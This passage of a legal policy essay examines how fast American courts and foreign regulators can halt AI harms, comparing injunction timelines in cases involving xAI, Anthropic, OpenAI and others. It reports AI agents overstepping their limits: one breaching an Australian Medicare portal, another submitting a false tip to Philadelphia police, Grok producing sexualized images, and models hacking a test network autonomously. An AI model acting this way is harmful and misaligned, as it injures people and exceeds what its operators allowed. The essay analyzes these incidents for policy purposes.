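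Frank denied a preliminary injunction five weeks later. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes him as writing that xAI would have acted sooner if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm". He also found that the hardships and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, because nobody disputed that nudification causes harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim.

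A recent appeals court ruling supported him. In February, the Eighth Circuit refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law for a legislator who had waited 16 months to ask, saying the delay undercut the usual "sense of urgency", according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). But that law was already in force while she waited, whereas xAI sued before the nudification ban applied to anyone.

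Mike Masnick of Techdirt mocked the second ruling as a statute of limitations on the First Amendment. He had expected Frank to examine the law's flaws once there was time for full argument. He warned that a later ruling for xAI would let people think the courts approved of nudification apps.

Masnick is right to separate the two rulings. Judge Frank had two days to decide on the temporary restraining order, which was xAI's fault because it could have made the same arguments in May. By September he had received full briefing and held a hearing, so xAI's delay no longer prevented a careful decision. Under *Elrod*, even a brief loss of speech is irreparable, and a plaintiff's delay doesn't reduce that loss once the law takes effect. A court also can't fully weigh the hardships to each side without considering the merits, because a state has little legitimate interest in enforcing an unconstitutional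 law.

Other judges treat delay differently. xAI waited about 15 months after California passed its training-data law and sued three days before it took effect, but Judge Bernal still considered the merits. He rejected the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Companies cannot count on a judge to excuse delay, though. Anthropic sued ten days after the Pentagon announced its penalties and won an injunction 17 days later. xAI appealed Frank's ruling the day he issued it, and the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold without saying whether it disagreed with him about the delay.

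### Whom an injunction protects

An injunction against the government may protect only the company that wins it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), several judges had blocked nationwide President Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that federal judges probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions. An injunction should go no further than is needed to give complete relief to the parties who sued.

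If xAI had persuaded Frank, he could have barred Minnesota from enforcing the ban against xAI, but a small image-editing company that could not afford a lawsuit would still have faced penalties of $500,000. Companies can partly avoid this limit by suing as a class or through a trade association, and an order may incidentally benefit others when a judge cannot protect the plaintiff any other way. The justices also left open whether a judge may set aside a federal agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that option is not available for export controls. If Legion LegalTech had won its challenge to the June order, the judge might have let Anthropic serve Legion and left the restriction in place for every other customer.

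### Proving harm from a model nobody has released

Judges do issue TROs against OpenAI's products when the harm is familiar. In November 2025, a federal judge granted one to Cameo, a company that sells personalized celebrity videos, in a trademark dispute over a feature of OpenAI's Sora video app. The judge found all four factors satisfied, including that Cameo was likely to win its claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order*). Federal trademark law makes a TRO easier to get, because a judge presumes irreparable harm once the trademark owner shows that it will probably win. The order also had little effect on users, because OpenAI could keep the feature under another name.

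A product that does not exist yet is harder to judge. In another trademark case, OpenAI told an appeals court that an injunction was "based on guesses" about its future products (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI Tells 9th Circ. TM Injunction Is 'Based On Guesses'*). It would surely say the same about an order against an untrained model. In the trademark case, a judge could at least compare two names, but nobody can test an untrained model. The government would have to argue from earlier models, planned computing power and the developer's own forecasts.

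The evidence is better once the model exists, even if customers cannot use it. Government testers can measure what it does, and the developer's internal records may show what has already gone wrong. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so Florida can argue that an order issued only after release would come too late. But a judge could issue a narrower order requiring OpenAI to test such models without internet access, which would address that danger without stopping the company from building them.

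### When nobody can undo the release

In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group that designs guns for 3D printers, to take its files off the internet because posting them might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. The group sued two years later and sought a preliminary injunction. In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit ruled two to one for the government without deciding whether the group was likely to win.

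The majority thought that a temporary loss of speech mattered less than a permanent harm to national security. If the judges wrongly refused the injunction, the group would have to wait until the end of the case to post its files, but if they wrongly granted it, people around the world would copy the files, and a later ruling for the government could not undo that. Judge Edith Jones dissented, objecting that her colleagues had left a serious prior restraint in place without examining whether it was lawful.

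Jones's argument was stronger. Publication is usually permanent and a delay is usually temporary, so the majority's reasoning works against almost anyone who wants to publish. The comparison, like Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" in the hydrogen bomb case, is sound only if the judge also considers how likely the harm is.

The majority was right about the copies, however. The government settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 and agreed to let it publish. The group posted files a few days before a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement with a TRO. By then people had downloaded the files thousands of times, and a judge who could order them off the group's website had no way to remove those copies.

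Model weights present the same problem, which gives the government a good argument for a short order keeping a dangerous model's weights private until a judge can hear the evidence. The argument is much weaker for hosted access, because the developer can switch the model off if it later loses. Switching it off would not undo an attack carried out or a fake nude image made in the meantime, so the government could try to prove that such harm is likely to occur before trial. If it cannot, a judge could allow hosted access and forbid only publication of the weights.

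## Can courts act as fast as AI harms develop?

American judges can temporarily block a publication or product within a day or two of a request, but they have taken from about two weeks to nine months to decide whether the block was right. Some AI harms unfold within hours or days. In at least two incidents in 2026, the affected authorities took about two months or longer to learn what an AI agent had done, so a faster court would not have helped.

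### How long the cases took

The table counts days from the event that set off each dispute. It counts from the day the lawsuit was filed if the plaintiff chose to wait before suing or if no single event stands out.

| Dispute | Day 0 | First ruling on a halt | Final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers | *New York Times* starts publishing, June 13, 1971 | Day 2: judge freezes publication | Day 17: newspapers win |
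| *Progressive* | Government sues, March 8, 1979 | Day 1: judge freezes the article | None; government gives up on day 193 |
| *TikTok v. Garland* | President Biden signs the law, April 24, 2024 | Day 226: appeals court upholds it | Day 268: Supreme Court upholds it |
| *Anthropic v. Department of War* | President Trump's order to agencies, February 27, 2026 | Day 27: judge blocks the penalties | Day 181: Anthropic wins most claims |
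| *Florida v. OpenAI* | Florida sues, June 1, 2026 | None reported by day 187; Florida asked for one on day 119 | None |
| Commerce's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter arrives, June 12, 2026 | None; models go offline on day 0 | None; Commerce lifts the order on day 18 |
| Legion LegalTech's suit over that order | Legion sues, June 23, 2026 | None known; Commerce lifts the order on day 7 | None known |
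| *xAI v. Ellison* | xAI sues, July 27, 2026 | Day 4: judge refuses a TRO; day 39: refuses a preliminary injunction | None |

The Pentagon Papers case went through three levels of federal courts in the 15 days after the government sued. The newspapers were under restraint the whole time, so each day of delay added to the injury they complained of. Justice Harlan, dissenting, called the Supreme Court's pace "almost irresponsibly feverish", and Chief Justice Burger objected that no judge at any level knew all the facts.

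On day 18 in *Progressive*, Judge Warren extended his order blocking publication. Eight days later, a letter from Ray Kidder pointed to public sources for the bomb's design. Warren had therefore ruled without some of the best evidence against the injunction, and the magazine could not publish the article for another 175 days.

TikTok's 268 days are weak evidence of how fast judges can work. Congress gave ByteDance 270 days to sell the app and sent any challenge straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The ban had not started, so users lost nothing while the judges deliberated. Anthropic, by contrast, was losing business during the 27 days before Judge Lin's injunction.

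The parties caused much of the delay in the xAI and Florida cases. xAI waited 81 days after Minnesota enacted its ban. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Rohrer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting*). The two sides then spent the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. On September 14, 105 days after Florida sued, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a judge had returned the case to state court. Florida asked for its injunction two weeks later.

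Quick rulings on emergency relief can also delay a decision on the law itself. On August 19, the state asked the judge to dismiss xAI's suit, arguing in part that the ban was constitutional. Both sides then asked him to set that motion aside until he had ruled on the preliminary injunction, and he agreed on September 1, according to AI Challenge Watch. He denied the injunction three days later without discussing the First Amendment.

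The Commerce Department acted much faster than any of these judges because Secretary Lutnick skipped the steps a court would have required, holding no hearing and publishing no evidence. Legion sued on the eleventh day, complaining that "the pace of frontier AI advancement is blistering". A judge could have ruled within a week, as the one in Minnesota did for xAI. But Legion had only signalled that it would ask for a preliminary order, according to The Next Web, and Lutnick lifted the restriction seven days after Legion sued.

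### How quickly the harm arrives

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in real photographs or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, this took nine days, which works out to about 200,000 images a day.

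The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated a higher figure. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days from December 29 and, with the help of AI, classed 65% of the sample as sexualized images of women, men or children. That implies about 3 million such images in total, or 273,000 a day. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 a minute, including one of a child every 41 seconds.

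These figures count sexualized images, whether or not they were unlawful. Some show people in bikinis, and some may be users' edits of their own pictures. A judge could not have forbidden all of them, but even a small fraction would mean many victims.

X limited the feature to paying users on January 9, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026), and restricted it further on January 14. If someone had sued on December 29 and the case had moved as quickly as Anthropic's did after the event that triggered it, an injunction would have come on January 25, eleven days after X's second restriction. A TRO on the fourth day could have prevented many of the images, since roughly 1.9 million of the nonprofit's estimated 3 million came after that. The Amsterdam court issued its order on day 87, and Minnesota enacted a ban on day 129 that took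 effect on day 215, so both measures could only prevent another wave.

A computer intrusion can be over much sooner. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The model's median cost per run was $168.

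The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real attack through the public version of the model would be harder. But models are quickly getting better at such attacks. In April the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, finished an easier 32-step attack on a weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute.

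No judge could stop a first intrusion that takes five hours, so a court order is more useful against a series of attacks than against the first one. Officials with the power to shut down a hosted model might stop the first attack, but only if they knew about it while it was happening. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply after Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. An attack that began when the letter arrived and matched the institute's fastest run would have finished at 10:39 p.m., so the shutdown would have interrupted it.

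*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now. This advice is sensible because stronger defenses also work against attackers whose models are beyond the reach of American courts.

Courts have the least time to act when a developer publishes a model's weights. DeepSeek's R1 model is roughly 700 gigabytes, which takes a little over an hour and a half to download at one gigabit per second. DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, and within about a week Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, counted more than 500 modified versions, which together had been downloaded 2.5 million times.

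A court order against releasing model weights is useful only if it comes before they are published. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove the copies but could not recover them. A court can act in time when a developer announces a release date in advance, but not when someone leaks or steals the files.

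### Noticing, deciding and taking effect

To halt a harm, somebody must notice it, a judge or official must decide what to do, and the decision must take effect. Each step takes time, and the case timetables above mostly cover the second.

A 2026 incident suggests that a government can take months to learn of an AI harm. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare statistics portal in Australia. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not hear about it until September, two to four months later depending on the exact dates.

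In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police received the tip, which was marked as spam, but had no way of knowing that a model had written it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) cover the incident.

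Both delays were longer than the 27 days before Lin's injunction and the 39 days before the second ruling in xAI's case, but shorter than the 181 days before Lin's judgment. Two incidents are too few to show what is typical, and these two became news partly because the delays were so long. Still, even a fast court could not have stopped either incident, because each was over long before the people affected could have asked a judge to act.

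The Grok images were different because Grok posted them in public, where victims, journalists and regulators could see them within days. When an agent misbehaves on someone else's computer system, the best evidence may be in the developer's logs. The developer may not know what happened, as Sutton reported of some incidents in Florida's motion.

Reporting laws address only part of this problem. New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents both start when the developer learns of the incident. They help the government find out soon after the developer does, but do not help if the developer has not noticed. To get incidents discovered sooner, a legislature would have to require monitoring or let outside evaluators examine the logs. Either measure would probably have helped more in Australia and Philadelphia than a faster court.

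The third delay depends on what the order targets. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours. A partial restriction may leave gaps. After X limited image editing on its platform, Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in photographs. Legislatures often delay a law's effective date to give companies time to comply, as Minnesota did for 86 days. An order to withdraw published weights may never fully take effect.

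### What happens to AI during a 181-day case

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 110 days.

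A 181-day case therefore spans about 1.65 doublings (181 ÷ 110), which roughly triples the time horizon (2^1.65 ≈ 3.1). If the best model could handle nine-hour tasks when the lawsuit was filed, the best model at judgment would handle tasks of about 28 hours. The time horizon would grow by only about 20% over 27 days, but more than fivefold over the 268 days of the TikTok dispute.

Agencies face the same problem as courts. An ordinary federal rule can spend 210 to 240 days in review and public comment. AI models' time horizons would roughly quadruple in that period. Mark and Scher expect models, methods and safety techniques to advance faster than rulemaking, and conclude that an AI agency would have to review its rules often. They add that a threshold that seems arbitrary when an agency proposes it may look reasonable months later.

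This calculation measures ability, not harm. Finishing a longer programming task is not dangerous in itself, and a model that can complete tasks three times as long does not cause three times as many break-ins. Harm also depends on whether the developer releases the model, how well its safeguards work, how many people want to misuse it, and how defenders use the same technology. AI-enabled crime could fall while METR's trend continues, or harm could rise sharply without any new model because criminals have learned to use an old one.

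The trend matters more for some orders than for others. A named model's weights do not change during a case, although people may find new ways to use them. But Florida wants to stop OpenAI from building models that do not exist yet, and the evidence about those could be badly out of date by the final ruling. A halt on a named model can also lose its purpose if rivals catch up before then, so judges have a reason to revisit a temporary halt every few weeks instead of leaving it in place until the case ends.

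### Regulators that need no court first

In several other countries, an official can stop an AI service first, and the company can challenge the decision in court afterwards. Italy's data protection authority did this to ChatGPT in 2023. On March 20, a software fault exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages.

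The authority relied on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets national regulators temporarily ban the processing of personal data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check. The authority announced the end of its investigation in December 2024, more than 20 months after the halt.

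Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data on January 30, 2025, ten days after the company released R1. Two days before the order, the authority had asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The order could not remove the weights that people had already downloaded.

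Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, 12 days after the start of the period the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Both governments blocked access through internet providers. Users can often evade such blocks with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. The blocks also cut off lawful uses of Grok unrelated to images. Malaysia restored access on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, both after X promised safeguards.

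The European Commission has broader powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but it can shorten this period in an emergency.

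The fastest American judges acted at least as quickly as these regulators. Italy took ten days from the ChatGPT leak to its order, while judges blocked the Pentagon Papers on day 2 and the hydrogen bomb article on day 1. But the regulators can start on their own, without finding a plaintiff, posting security or persuading a judge that they will probably win. They are also not bound by the First Amendment's presumption against prior restraints, which would make a block on an entire chatbot very hard to defend in the United States.

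### The cost of halting the wrong model

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) measured the effect of Italy's sudden ChatGPT ban by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

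That suggests a brief halt does limited damage when users can switch to something else or evade the block. But the recovery also means the ban soon stopped keeping many people away from ChatGPT. And the study covers programmers in 2023, when few businesses had built products on a chatbot, whereas companies like Legion depend much more heavily on one supplier's models.

The Pentagon's penalties against Anthropic show that harm can occur before even a fairly quick court steps in. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of the president's announcement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a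 rival's model. Judge Lin's injunction stopped the penalties on day 27 but could not make customers return.

A mistaken halt can also reduce safety. Rozenshtein points out that export controls on a model's weights could bar foreign employees from working on it, including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried officials. The June order also interrupted the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

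Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a model offline costs its users and developer $10 million a day, and that leaving it online would cause $100 million of damage a day if it is dangerous. On money alone, a halt is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 10%. That threshold is the same however long the halt lasts, but a mistaken halt costs $70 million if a judge ends it after a week and $1.81 billion if it lasts 181 days.

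American law deliberately sets a higher threshold than this calculation, partly because the calculation omits the value of the speech that a halt suppresses. If the order restricts speech, Justice Stewart's test would require near certainty of harm rather than a one-in-ten chance. But the calculation supports treating a seven-day order more leniently than an open-ended one, especially when, as in the Grok wave, the harm is continuing and the developer can stop it by switching off a hosted service.

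Lutnick's order had no end date and no scheduled hearing, and no judge ever examined whether the danger justified the shutdown. If officials had been required to present their evidence to a judge within a week, the models would still have gone offline on June 12, and the judge would have tested the government's claim by June 19.
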